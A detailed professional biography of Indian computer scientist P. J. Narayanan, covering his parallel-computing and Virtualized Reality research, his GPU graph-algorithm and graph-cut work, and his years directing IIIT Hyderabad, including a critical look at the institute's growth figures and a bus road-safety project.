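# P. J. Narayanan: a professional biography

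## Education and research in the United States, 1984 to 1996

P. J. Narayanan (born 1963 in Alwaye, Kerala) is an Indian computer scientist who works on computer graphics, parallel computing and computer vision, the study of how computers extract information such as shape or identity from images. He is a professor at the International Institute of Information Technology, Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad), a research university founded in 1998 and run as a non-profit public-private partnership. He was its director from April 2013 to August 2025.

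Narayanan earned a B.Tech with honours in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology, Kharagpur, in 1984, then joined the research and development division of the computer company CMC in Secunderabad. He worked there for two years as an associate development engineer in a group that made a word processor for Indian languages, and helped design its second-generation hardware. In 1986 he left for graduate study at the University of Maryland, College Park. His faculty page lists a master's degree in 1989 and a doctorate in 1992. The University of Maryland's *Alumnus P.J. Narayanan Elected Director of IIIT at Hyderabad* (2013) also dates the doctorate to 1992 and names his adviser, the vision researcher Larry Davis.

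### Small images on large machines

Davis's group had a contract from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, to study robots and vehicles that steer by camera. It had already written software that drove an experimental vehicle, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, around a test track in Denver. One of Narayanan's early reports, which he wrote in 1989 with Behzad Kamgar-Parsi and Davis, was about reconstructing rough terrain that an off-road vehicle's range sensor cannot measure. The sensor measures the distance to the ground ahead, but a ridge hides the ground behind it and leaves a gap in the terrain map, called a "range shadow". Davis, DeMenthon and Bestul (1990), in *Vision-Based Navigation and Parallel Computing*, considered classical interpolation methods unsuitable for these gaps.

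His main doctoral subject also came from the driving software. That program predicted where the edges of the road would appear in the next picture and searched only small windows around those places. Processing fewer pixels saves time on an ordinary computer, but it saved none on the group's Connection Machine. This was a SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") machine, a parallel computer in which many processors carry out the same instruction on different data. Programmers normally assigned one processor to each pixel, so a window of 32 by 32 pixels used 1,024 processors. On the largest Connection Machine, which had 65,536, more than 98 per cent of the processors would sit idle, and the step would take as long as it would for a picture with 64 times as many pixels.

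A program that works only on edges also wastes nearly every processor, because edges make up perhaps 2 to 5 per cent of the pixels in an image, by Davis and colleagues' estimate. Programs that analyse an image at several resolutions have the same problem at the coarser ones.

One remedy is to give each pixel a whole cluster of processors. Davis and colleagues thought this would need extensive hardware support. Narayanan pursued the alternative of copying the small image as many times as the machine will hold and using each copy for a different part of the job. Davis, Chen and Narayanan (1990), in *Connection machine vision*, divided the method into four steps: embedding, distribution, decomposition and collection. Their example was a histogram, which counts the pixels at each brightness level. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 65,536 processors hold 64 copies of a 32 by 32 image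 and the histogram has 256 levels.

Embedding is the choice of which processor holds which pixel of which copy. The Connection Machine's wiring formed a hypercube, in which each processor has a binary address and wires join processors whose addresses differ in one bit. With 65,536 processors, the address has 16 bits and no processor is more than 16 wires from any other. In a flat 256 by 256 grid, a message between opposite corners would need 510 steps. Five bits can give a pixel's row, five its column and six its copy number. If the programmer numbers rows and columns in a Gray code, an ordering in which successive numbers differ by a single bit, neighbouring pixels are held by directly linked processors. The same pixel in two different copies is at most six wires away. These short distances matter because most image operations move data between neighbours and the results from all the copies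 must be combined at the end.

Distribution makes the copies by doubling their number each round. The original is sent along one wire to make two, both are sent again to make four, and after six rounds there are 64. Real programs may need to copy several windows at once, and the messages must then be scheduled so that they do not block each other.

Decomposition divides the work among the copies. This is awkward on SIMD hardware because all the copies must run the same program, though each processor can apply the common instruction to different data if the difference follows a simple rule. In the histogram, copy 0 takes brightness levels 0 to 3, copy 1 takes levels 4 to 7, and so on up to copy 63. Every processor runs the same instructions, comparing its pixel with four times its copy number, then with that product plus one, plus two, and plus three. Each copy therefore counts 4 levels instead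 of 256.

The same technique works for convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. In the scheme Davis and colleagues described, each pixel in one copy fetches the value to its north, while each pixel in the next copy fetches the value to its north-east. Each copy then holds one term of the sum.

Collection combines the pieces. Pairs of copies exchange their results, so each copy has 8 levels after one exchange, 16 after two, and all 256 after six. Davis and colleagues wanted the complete result in every copy because the next operation on the image would probably need all the copies again, although gathering it in a single master copy would have taken less work.

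Using 64 copies makes the histogram less than 64 times faster, because copying and collecting take time too. Suppose that each message takes one unit of time and everything else takes none. Adding up a count over 1,024 pixels by pairwise exchange takes 10 units, so a single copy that handles all 256 levels one after another needs 2,560. With 64 copies working in parallel, the machine takes 6 units for distribution, 40 for counting 4 levels per copy, and 252 for passing counts between copies (4 in the first exchange, 8 in the second, up to 128 in the last). The total is 298 units, a speed-up of between eight and nine. A better summing method would change these figures, but whether replication saves time would still depend on the operation and on the wiring.

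Narayanan studied that dependence in *Analysis of replicated data algorithms on processor array architectures* (1991). He worked out the conditions for a speed-up on three kinds of interconnection network and compared the analysis with runs on the Connection Machine. He found that replication could give a significant gain even on a three-dimensional mesh, where each processor is wired only to its immediate neighbours. This matters because the hypercube is the most favourable case, and a method that worked only there would have had little use beyond one manufacturer's product.

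*Replicated data algorithms in image processing* (Narayanan and Davis, 1992) presented the technique in a journal. *Effective use of SIMD parallelism in low- and intermediate-level vision* (Narayanan, Chen and Davis, 1992) dealt with small windows and contours, and reported experiments on a Connection Machine CM-2 with 16,384 processors. In August 1992 Narayanan issued a longer report, which by its date and scope was probably his thesis or something close to it. It sorted SIMD machines into six classes by how much freedom each processor has to choose its own instructions, its own operands, or the partner it communicates with, a freedom that decomposition depends on. The report also gave a way to derive a replicated algorithm automatically from an algebraic description of an image operation, and applied the technique to finding shortest paths in a graph.

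Rosenfeld (1994), summarising the work for its sponsor in *Vision-Based Navigation and Recognition*, reported "impressive speedups" on the CM-2 and on the MasPar MP-1, another SIMD machine. Azriel Rosenfeld was a colleague in the same laboratory and gave no figures for the speedups, so his report is evidence that the method worked on two real computers, but not much evidence of how well. Narayanan returned to the problem of keeping thousands of simple processors busy with a vision problem in his later work on graphics chips.

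### Virtualized Reality

From 1992 to 1996 Narayanan was on the research faculty of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh. He worked there with Takeo Kanade and Peter Rander on Virtualized Reality, a system for filming an event with many cameras and turning it into a 3D record that people can view from any position. In film and television, the director chooses the viewpoint during filming. In *Virtualized Reality*, Kanade, Narayanan and Rander (1995) proposed letting viewers choose it while watching, by steering a "soft-camera" through the recorded scene. A viewer could, for instance, see a ballet from the middle of the stage.

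The project grew out of a stereo machine that Kanade's group had running by 1993. The machine turned images from a set of cameras into a depth map, a grid that gives the distance from the camera to the point seen at each pixel. It produced 30 maps a second, each 256 by 256 pixels. One use was z-keying, which merges a real and a synthetic picture by showing whichever is nearer at each pixel, so that an actor can walk behind a computer-generated object. But a depth map made from one side of a scene doesn't cover the other side, and a viewer who moves too far sees gaps. The project therefore surrounded the event with cameras.

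The team built a system with 10 cameras in mid-1994 and expanded it to 51 in late 1995. The larger version, the 3D Dome, was a geodesic frame 5 metres across with the cameras pointing at its centre. Each camera had a field of view close to 90 degrees, and together they covered a space of about 3 by 3 by 2 metres, enough for one or two people to throw a ball. The cameras had to be close enough together for stereo matching to work.

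Kanade and Narayanan (2006), in *Historical Perspectives on 4D Virtualized Reality*, gave three reasons for using ordinary cameras: they do not intrude on the event, they are everywhere and they are inexpensive. Monochrome video at 640 by 480 pixels, one byte per pixel and 30 frames a second comes to about 9 megabytes a second per camera, or some 470 for the whole dome, and no affordable computer of 1995 could write that to disk. The team therefore gave every camera its own consumer video recorder, at a total cost of about 1,000 dollars per channel, and digitised the tapes afterwards.

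Timing was important because a hand moving at 3 metres a second travels 10 centimetres between frames, and two cameras that capture it at different moments will record it in different positions. A common signal synchronised all the cameras. The equipment also wrote a time code into each video signal so that the team could later find the 51 frames taken at the same instant.

The next job was to recover depth, and the principle is simple geometry. Take two cameras side by side, facing the same way, a distance B apart (the baseline), each with focal length F measured in pixels. A point at depth z and sideways position X appears at FX/z in one image and at F(X − B)/z in the other. The difference between these positions, the disparity d, is

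d = BF/z

With F = 500 pixels and a point 2.5 metres away, a baseline of 0.1 metres gives a disparity of 20 pixels, and a baseline of 0.5 metres gives 100. If the computer's match is off by one pixel, the depth shifts by about 12 centimetres with the short baseline but only about 2.5 centimetres with the long one, so wide spacing is better for precision.

The wide pair makes it harder to find the match. If the point could be anywhere between 1.5 and 4 metres away, the computer has to search about 21 pixels in the close pair and over 100 in the wide pair, and a longer search allows more chances of error. For example, if a shirt has stripes that repeat every 20 pixels and the true match in the wide pair is at 100 pixels, then 80 and 120 look just as good, and they would put the shirt at 3.1 or 2.1 metres. In the close pair, the nearest false matches are at 0 and 40 pixels, which would put the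 shirt infinitely far away or at 1.25 metres, both outside the range.

Multi-baseline stereo uses several pairs together and gets most of the benefit of each. Divide the equation by BF and it becomes d/(BF) = 1/z. The disparity of a point differs from pair to pair, but 1/z does not, because it describes the point and has nothing to do with the cameras' spacing. The computer can therefore run through candidate values of 1/z for a pixel in one reference image. For each candidate it works out the disparity that every pair should show, compares small patches of the images at those positions, and adds up the mismatches. The candidate with the lowest total wins. In the striped example the close pair rules out the false depths and the wide pair supplies the precision. (The dome's cameras pointed inwards and were not parallel, so the simple formula did not apply directly. The team had to calibrate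 all of them to one coordinate system, and any error there distorted the 3D shapes.)

To show the scene from a new angle, the software turned the depth map into a surface of triangles. It took each block of two by two neighbouring pixels, joined their points in space into two triangles, and covered these with the colours or greys of the original picture. A map of 256 by 256 pixels yields about 130,000 triangles. At the outline of a person, where one pixel lies on a shoulder and the next on the wall behind, a triangle between them would stretch across empty space. The software therefore left a hole wherever the depths along any side of a triangle differed by more than a set threshold.

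The holes correctly mark what the camera could not see, but they become visible when the viewer moves sideways. Another camera had usually seen the missing part. To draw a new view, the system started with the surface from the camera whose direction was closest to that of the requested view, filled the holes from the surfaces of neighbouring cameras, and blended the edges. It never needed a single consistent model of the scene, which is sensible when every depth map contains errors.

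In *Constructing Virtual Worlds Using Dense Stereo*, Narayanan, Rander and Kanade (1998) used results from the dome to present two options: a set of separate "visible surface models", and a single "complete surface model" that merges the depth maps of all the cameras into one volume. Standard graphics software can handle the complete model, and a designer can combine it with others or add synthetic objects to it, but it is harder to compute reliably. The paper came out in January 1998, more than a year after Narayanan had returned to India.

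In 2007, Kanade and Narayanan described Virtualized Reality as "one of the first" systems to record a large event as it changed over time, with a significant number of cameras, so that people could experience it later. Some accounts call it the first system to capture dynamic events in 3D, but the narrower claim is more credible. Recovering the shape of an object or a small space was already standard practice in computer vision, and other groups with similar aims published in the same years. The dome stood out for its scale and for covering the event from all sides.

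Virtualized Reality was one of several approaches to capturing a scene. A handful of pictures is enough for a nearly flat scene, but one with as much depth and detail as a porcupine (Kanade and Narayanan's example) requires either very many pictures or a good 3D model. Light-field methods, which other researchers introduced in 1996, used thousands of closely spaced views and almost no explicit modelling. Virtualized Reality used a few dozen views and relied heavily on stereo, so its pictures could be no better than its depth maps. The depth maps were not good enough by themselves, and the team corrected them by hand in the early work. The older stereo machine worked at video rate from one side, but the dome did not work live. The team recorded on tape, digitised the tapes and computed the scene afterwards.

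After Narayanan left Carnegie Mellon in 1996, Kanade's group removed some of these limits. Its 3D Room of 1998 had 49 cameras and 17 personal computers, which stored the images in memory instead of on tape. The memory filled up after just under 18 seconds at 15 frames a second. In 2002 the group opened a larger studio, 6.1 by 6.7 metres and 4.3 metres high, where 48 better cameras recorded straight to disk for hours, at about 8,000 dollars a channel.

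An offshoot of the project, called EyeVision, debuted on television at the Super Bowl, the American football championship, in January 2001. About 30 cameras on the stadium's second deck tracked and zoomed together, and the replay showed their pictures of a single instant in order, so that the view seemed to swing around the players. EyeVision switched from one real picture to the next without computing depth maps or creating new views, and viewers filled in the movement between pictures themselves.

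## From a defence laboratory to a research group in Hyderabad, 1996 to 2013

Narayanan returned to India in 1996 to join the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR), a Bangalore laboratory of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), India's military research agency. He lists CAIR as his only employer from then until 2000. He held the grades of Scientist D and Scientist E, and headed computer vision and virtual reality.

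Very little of this work is public. Biographical summaries credit him with starting several virtual-reality applications for DRDO and the armed forces, but don't name any. For 1998 and 1999, the publication list that IIIT Hyderabad hosts has only four items from outside Carnegie Mellon: a CAIR technical report and three conference papers. None of the titles mentions a military use. Two of the four items, on representing large virtual environments, suggest that he was still comparing single merged models with sets of partial ones, as in Virtualized Reality. He wrote the last of the four, on stereo matching, with C. V. Jawahar and Anoop Namboodiri, who both later worked with him in Hyderabad.

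### The Centre for Visual Information Technology

In 2000 Narayanan moved to IIIT Hyderabad as an associate professor and founded the Centre for Visual Information Technology (CVIT), which he headed until 2013. He was a visiting scientist at Microsoft Research in Redmond from May to July 2003, became a full professor in 2004, and was dean of research from 2006 to 2013.

Many of the group's early papers were about the geometry of multiple views, including how to recognise a flat shape after the camera has moved. The group also worked on reading printed Indian scripts by computer. CVIT's *Journal Publications* also includes papers on streaming large terrains, building a display wall from ordinary PCs, monitoring freight trains by camera, and disguising people's identities in video. According to CVIT, Million Meshesha, a member of the centre who worked on searching collections of document images,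 was the first student to earn a PhD from IIIT Hyderabad.

Jawahar now heads the centre. In July 2026 the press reported that it had won two prizes, which came from workshops held alongside CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences, according to IIIT Hyderabad's longer account, *IIIT-H’s Participation At Prestigious CVPR Conference Puts CVIT In Clear Focus* (2026). Dammala (2026), in *IIIT, Hyderabad Bags Top Honours at CVPR AI Conference*, and a short notice from the institute wrongly credited the prizes to the conference itself. Darshan Singh won best paper at a workshop on computer vision with small data, for adapting an image-and-text model to video using structured descriptions instead of millions of loosely captioned clips. Kunal Bhosikar was runner-up at a workshop on 3D geometry for scientific computing, for a fast way to remove unneeded triangles from 3D models, developed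 during an internship at TCS Research.

The main conference had its own best-paper award, with 15 finalists from about 16,000 submissions. The Indian Institute of Science announced that one finalist was its own. CVIT had one paper in the main conference, on generating images in which some objects partly hide others, and three more in a new "Findings" track for sound but more incremental work. The account from CVIT's institute does not name Narayanan as an author or adviser of any of these papers, so they are better evidence of what the group has become than of his own research.

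### Searching graphs with a graphics chip

Narayanan's best-known work at CVIT used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many simple processors, for problems unrelated to drawing images. To draw an image, a GPU runs the same short calculation for a million pixels. Many problems on graphs, which are networks of vertices joined by edges, also repeat one small step at every vertex. But a vertex's neighbours can be anywhere in memory, unlike a pixel's neighbours, which are stored next to it.

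Until late 2006, programmers who wanted to use a GPU for tasks other than graphics had to disguise them as drawing an image. Nvidia then introduced CUDA, which let people write general programs for its chips in an extended form of C and use any part of the memory. In December 2007, Harish and Narayanan's *Accelerating Large Graph Algorithms on the GPU Using CUDA* presented graph programs for the Nvidia 8800 GTX, a $600 card with 768 megabytes of memory. The card's 128 processors formed 16 groups of eight, and each group worked as a much smaller version of the SIMD machines Narayanan had programmed in Maryland. The paper cites his 1992 work on shortest paths for such machines.

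Breadth-first search finds the smallest number of edges between a starting vertex and every other vertex. For example, a search might start at vertex 0 in a graph with seven vertices, numbered 0 to 6, and edges 0–1, 0–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–6. The program stores each vertex's neighbours in one packed array of 14 entries, which begins with 1, 2 (the neighbours of 0), then 0, 3 (those of 1), then 0, 3, 4 (those of 2). A second array gives the position where each vertex's neighbours begin: 0, 2, 4, 7, 10, 12, 13. A table of all possible pairs would be simpler, but it would need 100 trillion entries for 10 million vertices.

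Three more arrays have one entry per vertex. One marks the frontier, the vertices whose neighbours the program must examine next. Another marks visited vertices, and the third holds distances. At the start, only vertex 0 is in the frontier. Its distance is 0, and every other distance is infinite.

The computer's main processor (CPU) then starts one thread, or small stream of instructions, for every vertex. A thread whose vertex is not in the frontier stops at once. Any other thread removes its vertex from the frontier and marks it as visited. It then gives each unvisited neighbour a distance one greater than the vertex's and adds that neighbour to the frontier. The CPU repeats the pass until the frontier is empty.

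| Pass | Frontier at the start | Vertices reached | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 5, 6 | none | – |

In the second pass, threads 1 and 2 both reach vertex 3 and write the distance 2, so it doesn't matter which writes last.

All seven threads start in each of the four passes, so the program makes 28 thread starts to process seven vertices. A conventional program keeps a queue of frontier vertices and processes only those. Harish and Narayanan rejected a queue because maintaining it and changing the number of threads at every level would have slowed the GPU.

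The table assumes that every thread reads its frontier entry before any thread changes one. This assumption fails on a large graph because the chip runs the threads in batches, and nothing in the printed breadth-first program stops a thread in a later batch from acting on a change made in the same pass. Their program for shortest paths, where edges have different lengths, prevents this by writing new distances to a separate array, which a second round of threads copies across after the first has finished.

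On a random graph of 10 million vertices with an average of six edges each, breadth-first search took one second and shortest paths took 1.5 seconds. Harish and Narayanan measured speed-ups of 20 to 50 times for breadth-first search and about 70 times for shortest paths over their own C++ programs on an AMD Athlon 64 3200+, a single-core consumer processor. Better-tuned CPU code might have narrowed the gap. They also cited a 40-processor Cray supercomputer that had searched 400 million vertices in under five seconds. The Cray was faster for the size of its graph but cost far more. The GPU's memory could hold only about 12 million vertices at six edges each.

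They also found that the best method for a CPU may not be the best for a GPU. One can find the shortest paths between all pairs of vertices with the standard Floyd–Warshall algorithm or by running the single-source program once from every vertex. The repeated runs were far slower than Floyd–Warshall on the CPU but faster on the GPU, where they handled 100,000 vertices in about 22 minutes.

The method slows down when a few vertices have many neighbours. Graphs with hubs of up to 1,000 edges took nearly twice as long as random ones, because a thread working through a hub's neighbours holds up the others in its group.

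The GPU did worse on road networks. On the map of the western United States, with 6 million vertices, breadth-first search took 7.9 seconds on the GPU and 6.7 on the CPU. The GPU was also slower on Florida and the eastern United States, and was faster only on the smallest map, New York, where it took 0.13 seconds and the CPU 0.31. Harish and Narayanan attributed the slow results to the low number of edges, two or three per vertex. In a random graph with six edges per vertex, most vertices are within about ten steps of the start, so the frontier soon becomes huge and keeps the chip busy. A road map can be thousands of steps across, and each step requires another pass over millions of mostly idle threads.

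Later programs dealt with some of these weaknesses. One approach gives levels with few vertices to the CPU and large ones to the GPU. Khorasani, Vora and colleagues, in *CuSha* (2014), traced much of the wasted capacity to the packed array of neighbours, which scatters memory accesses, and replaced the array with another layout. Pai and Pingali (2016), in *A Compiler for Throughput Optimization of Graph Algorithms on GPUs*, automated three important optimisations because programmers could not realistically try every combination by hand.

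### Cutting an object out of its background

The next problem was closer to computer vision. To separate an object from its background, a program must label every pixel as one or the other. It looks for the labelling x with the lowest total cost, or "energy":

E(x) = Σ D(p, x_p) + Σ V(x_p, x_q)

The first sum runs over all pixels p, and D measures how badly a label fits its pixel, so it is high if, say, the pixel's colour doesn't match the object. The second sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels, and V is a penalty for giving them different labels.

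In an invented example, three pixels, a, b and c, lie in a row. The penalties for labelling them object are 1, 6 and 1, the penalties for labelling them background are 9, 5 and 9, and each pair of neighbours with different labels adds 2. Judged alone, b is background. But labelling b background and the other two object gives a total of 1 + 5 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 11, while labelling all three object gives 8, the lowest possible total. A computer can check all eight labellings of three pixels, but the number of possible labellings for a picture of 640 by 480 pixels has more than 92,000 digits.

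A graph cut finds the best labelling without trying them all. The method adds two vertices to the grid of pixels, a source for "object" and a sink for "background". It links each pixel to the source with a capacity equal to the pixel's background cost, and to the sink with a capacity equal to its object cost. It links neighbouring pixels with capacity 2. A cut removes links until no route leads from source to sink, and the pixels still joined to the source are labelled as the object. The capacities removed add up to the energy of that labelling, so the cut with the smallest total capacity gives the best labelling. That smallest total equals the largest flow that the links can carry from source to sink, which is what the program computes.

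The usual CPU method searches for one complete route after another, which is hard to do in parallel. In *CUDA cuts*, Vineet and Narayanan (2008) used the push-relabel algorithm, in which each pixel interacts only with its neighbours, so every pixel can have its own thread. Each pixel has a height and a surplus of flow, which it can push only to a neighbour exactly one level lower. If a pixel has surplus but nowhere to push it, the program raises the pixel to one level above its lowest neighbour with spare capacity.

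In the example, the source first sends 9, 5 and 9 units to the three pixels. Pixels a and c can each pass 1 unit to the sink, and b passes all 5. The program then raises a and c above b, and each pushes 2 units to b, the most their links allow. Pixel b can pass only 1 of these 4 units to the sink. The sink has now received 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 units, which equals the cost of the best labelling, and the rest flows back to the source. All three links to the sink are full, so all three pixels belong to the object.

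When a and c push to b at the same moment, two threads may read the same old total, and one addition is lost. The 8800 GTX had no protection against this. In *CudaCuts*, a technical report on the project, Vineet and Narayanan therefore gave a version for such cards in which one round of threads records the pushes in a separate array and a second round adds them up. The newer GTX 280 could complete each addition without interference, which removed the extra step and cut the time on one test picture from 61 to 49 milliseconds.

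The published speeds are inconsistent. In the 2008 paper, Vineet and Narayanan reported over 150 cuts a second on 640 by 480 images with the 8800 GTX, where the best CPU program took over 100 milliseconds for one. The technical report has these times for the faster GTX 280, excluding the time to set up the graph:

| Test image | CPU (ms) | GPU (ms) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 188 | 37 | 5.1 |
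| Sponge | 142 | 44 | 3.2 |
| Person | 140 | 61 | 2.3 |
| Synthetic | 480 | 33 | 14.5 |

The table's results for the three photographs work out to 16 to 27 cuts a second, but the report's conclusion gives "over 90" and a speed-up of 10 to 12 times. The table is safer to rely on because its figures are for particular images. The difference may be partly due to when the program stops. After ten iterations on the sponge picture, only 643 of its 307,200 pixels had the wrong label, but the program needed many more iterations to finish.

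Those last iterations are the slow part. After the first few, only 5 to 10 per cent of the blocks of pixels still exchange any flow, and the rest of the chip does no useful work, much as on the Connection Machine. Vineet and Narayanan reduced the waste by processing inactive blocks only once every ten iterations. For video, they reused the previous frame's result, which cut the time to about 4 milliseconds a frame when little had changed.

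Narayanan's doctoral adviser Larry Davis and two colleagues had already run graph cuts with CUDA in 2007, with speed-ups of 2 to 4.5 times. Vineet and Narayanan put their own code online for others to use. Vineet's master's thesis, *Speeding Up MRF Optimization Using Graph Cuts For Computer Vision* (2010), extended the method to problems with more than two labels by solving a series of two-label cuts. One of these problems was stereo matching, the basis of Virtualized Reality. A standard test pair with 16 possible depths took 0.95 seconds on the GPU and 5.4 seconds on the CPU. Nvidia later offered its own graph-cut routine and made it about 2.5 times faster in CUDA 4.1.

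Narayanan's group later wrote GPU programs for other tasks, including spanning trees, matrix decomposition and ray tracing. A paper on sorting strings that Narayanan wrote with Aditya Deshpande won the prize for best GPU paper at the High Performance Computing conference in 2013. By about that year, the 2007 graph paper had 296 citations on Google Scholar and the 2008 one had 148.

### Conferences, ACM India and awards

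CVIT brought the Asian Conference on Computer Vision to Hyderabad, where it ran from 13 to 16 January 2006. Narayanan edited the two volumes of proceedings with Shree Nayar and Heung-Yeung Shum.

From 2009 he helped build up ACM India, the Indian arm of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computer scientists. He was president of ACM India from 2012 to 2014. He later served on ACM's Technology Policy Council and, according to ACM, chaired the committee for its Distinguished Service Award in 2024–25.

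In 2008 Nvidia made him a CUDA Fellow for his contributions to general-purpose computing on GPUs. CVIT announced that he was the first CUDA Fellow from India, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opened an Nvidia Visual Computing Lab at the institute. The fellowship recognised real technical work, but Nvidia also sold the chips and wanted researchers to adopt CUDA.

In 2013, ACM gave Narayanan its Presidential Award for helping it improve the quality of computing education and research in India.

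## Directing IIIT Hyderabad, 2013 to 2025

Narayanan became director of IIIT Hyderabad in April 2013, succeeding Rajeev Sangal. The institute was 15 years old, and its business incubator housed more than 40 start-ups, according to Careerindia's *IIIT, Hyderabad plans to increase intake of students from 2014* (2013).

The institute had received land and its first buildings at the start, but had to find the money for everything else. Narayanan told Chakraborty in *IIIT-Hyderabad has the largest group in AI and machine learning in India* that much of the research money came from government departments and public bodies such as DRDO, and that the institute had to compete for it project by project. Companies paid for other work, and the institute added part of its income from tuition and executive education. Narayanan compared the model to those of Caltech and MIT.

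IIIT Hyderabad's income from sponsored research is unsteady. The education ministry ranks Indian colleges through the National Institutional Ranking Framework (NIRF) and publishes the data they submit. The institute reported 181 million rupees of this income in 2014–15 and only 88 million two years later. Its NIRF return (2026) shows that the figure reached 532 million in 2022–23, then fell to 335 million in 2024–25. The 2024–25 income equalled 28 per cent of that year's running costs, down from 60 per cent two years earlier.

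In an interview for EducationWorld's *P.J. Narayanan*, he called India's spending on research "very inadequate" and its funding procedures confusing. His institute dealt with 42 funding agencies for 50 projects in 2024–25. India's Department of Science and Technology put research spending at 0.64 per cent of GDP in 2020–21, when China spent about 2.4 per cent and the United States about 3.5. Business pays for most research in those two countries but well under half in India, so a bigger government budget would close only part of the gap.

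### Research training and who receives it

Narayanan told Chakraborty that the institute trains students for the last job of their careers, 40 years after graduation, not the first. He argued that research teaches people to explore problems with no set method and to learn by themselves. Those habits can last a lifetime and make the skills of the day easy to pick up.

The institute has research centres instead of traditional departments, and students usually start working with one in their second year. Narayanan told EducationWorld that over 60 per cent of undergraduates spend two years on research projects. He also said the curriculum makes every student a researcher, which is hard to reconcile with that figure unless coursework counts as research.

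Nobody can test the 40-year argument yet, because the first students graduated in 2002. The available evidence is about first jobs. Of the 268 undergraduates who finished on time in 2024–25, 246 took jobs and 22 went on to further study. Those on five-year programmes were more likely to continue studying (20 of 118) than those on four-year programmes (2 of 150). The median starting salary on the four-year programmes was 3.44 million rupees, so employers value these graduates, but the institute also selects them through a very competitive entrance exam.

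That selection is the most obvious weakness of the model. Narayanan's successor, Sandeep Shukla, said in an interview (Tiwari, 2025, *IIIT Hyderabad reputation on par with many IITs, no need to worry*) that most students who enter through the national exam come from relatively privileged backgrounds. Because the institute funds itself, it is exempt from India's rules on reserving places for disadvantaged castes and tribes. Central government colleges must reserve 49.5 per cent of places for these groups. At IIIT Hyderabad they made up 4 per cent of undergraduates in 2024–25 (55 of 1,370), about the same as in 2017–18. The true share may be higher, since students have little reason to declare their category when it doesn't affect their admission.

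Over the same seven years, the share of undergraduates whom the institute classed as economically disadvantaged rose from 6 to 12 per cent, and the share of women rose from 18 to 23 per cent. The institute has a special admission route for able students who could not afford coaching for the exam, and companies pay some of their fees. In 2024–25, the institute or private donors paid the full tuition of 140 undergraduates.

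### Did the institute double in size?

In IIIT Hyderabad's *New Director Handover*, Narayanan said that admissions, graduates and faculty had doubled during his term. The published figures only partly support this.

| Measure | Early in his term | At or near the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate places | 310 (2013–14) | 310 (2024–25) | none |
| All degrees awarded | 355 (2013) | 529 (2025) | up 49% |
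| Undergraduate degrees | 138 (2013) | 274 (2025) | doubled |
| PhDs awarded | 6 (2013) | 17 (2025) | nearly tripled |
| Faculty | 85 (2016–17) | about 110 (2025) | up 29% |
| Papers a year | 242 (2014–16 average) | about 610 (2024–25) | up 2.5 times |
| Patents granted | 0 (2014–16, three years) | 29 (2024) | – |

The degree figures come from The Hans India's *IIIT Convocation Held; 355 Students Excel* (2013) and IIIT Hyderabad's *24th Convocation 2025* (2025). The newspaper reported 38 undergraduate degrees for 2013, but its figures add up to 355 only if the number was 138.

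The evidence that admissions doubled under Narayanan is weak. According to the institute's return to NIRF (2019), it admitted 215 first-year undergraduates in 2012–13, the last intake before he took over, and 267 in 2013–14. The number was 301 in 2020–21, 40 per cent more than in 2012–13. Some of the expansion came before his time, when the five-year programmes grew from 90 places in 2011–12 to 150 a year later. The returns leave out several hundred students on other programmes, so total admissions may have grown faster.

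If faculty numbers doubled, the institute must have had only about 55 members in 2013 and then added 30 in less than four years. That is possible, but the published figures start too late to confirm it.

Research output grew more than student numbers did, although the two paper counts are not strictly comparable because the first is from the Scopus database and the second is the institute's own. A year later, the institute's *IIIT-H Celebrates 25th Convocation* reported just 371 publications "since 2025". Such a large drop in one year probably has something to do with how the institute counted publications.

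### New centres for AI

Much of the new research was in AI. In 2015 the software company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) paid for the Kohli Centre on Intelligent Systems (KCIS), which brought together the institute's existing groups in language, vision, robotics and related fields. Business Standard's *TCS to set up research centre at IIIT-Hyderabad* reported an investment of 200 million rupees and a building of 60,000 square feet. Narayanan later credited KCIS with a large part in the institute's standing in AI.

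Two centres for applied work followed in 2020. Intel, Telangana's state government, the Public Health Foundation of India and the institute launched INAI, which Intel (2020) described as a centre for using AI on "population scale problems" in healthcare and transport. Later that year, India's Department of Science and Technology set up iHub-Data, a Technology Innovation Hub at the institute, under a national programme on cyber-physical systems. The hub and INAI have worked together on healthcare and transport projects.

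The institute also contributed to Bhashini, a government effort to translate speech between Indian languages. The institute's language researchers had worked on such problems for two decades. Narayanan listed Bhashini among the achievements of his term, along with work on the systems that detect duplicate records in India's national identity database. Both were joint efforts, and he described the institute's role in Bhashini as "contributions".

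### iRASTE: road safety in Nagpur

The best-documented of the applied projects is iRASTE, which put driver-warning devices on city buses in Nagpur. It began in September 2021, after India's transport minister called for the country to halve road deaths by 2025. The institute's partners were the city, INAI, Intel, the vehicle maker Mahindra and the government's Central Road Research Institute. Jawahar was on the project team. Narayanan was not listed on it, so he was probably involved as director of the institute that had built the centre behind the project.

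The devices warned drivers about possible collisions, the distance to other vehicles and their speed. The team combined the locations of these alerts with the shape of the road to predict "greyspots", places where crashes were likely but not yet common. It gave the city proposals for the 16 most serious. The project also trained 1,400 drivers and prepared new road designs for 38 known accident sites, but the city had finished repairs at only four of them by April 2024.

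Narayanan told Chakraborty that the project fitted devices to about 300 buses, but the project's own account, by INAI, gives 150 city buses and 50 school buses.

INAI's main result is that the 150 city buses with devices had "41% lower accidents" than 250 buses without them between January and August 2023. INAI gives no accident counts and does not say whether the comparison is per bus, per kilometre or between totals. If the 250 ordinary buses had 100 accidents, for example, 150 buses would have 60 at the same rate, which is 40 per cent fewer. The devices therefore made almost no difference if the 41 per cent compares totals, but had a large effect if it compares rates, because the 150 buses in this example would then have had about 35 accidents instead of 60.

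Even a true difference in rates would not prove that the devices caused it, because buses with devices may have had different routes or better drivers. A fair test would assign the devices at random or compare each group with its own earlier record. INAI also reports that drivers' risk scores fell by 30 per cent. These scores count alerts per kilometre, not crashes, so the fall suggests that drivers changed their behaviour.

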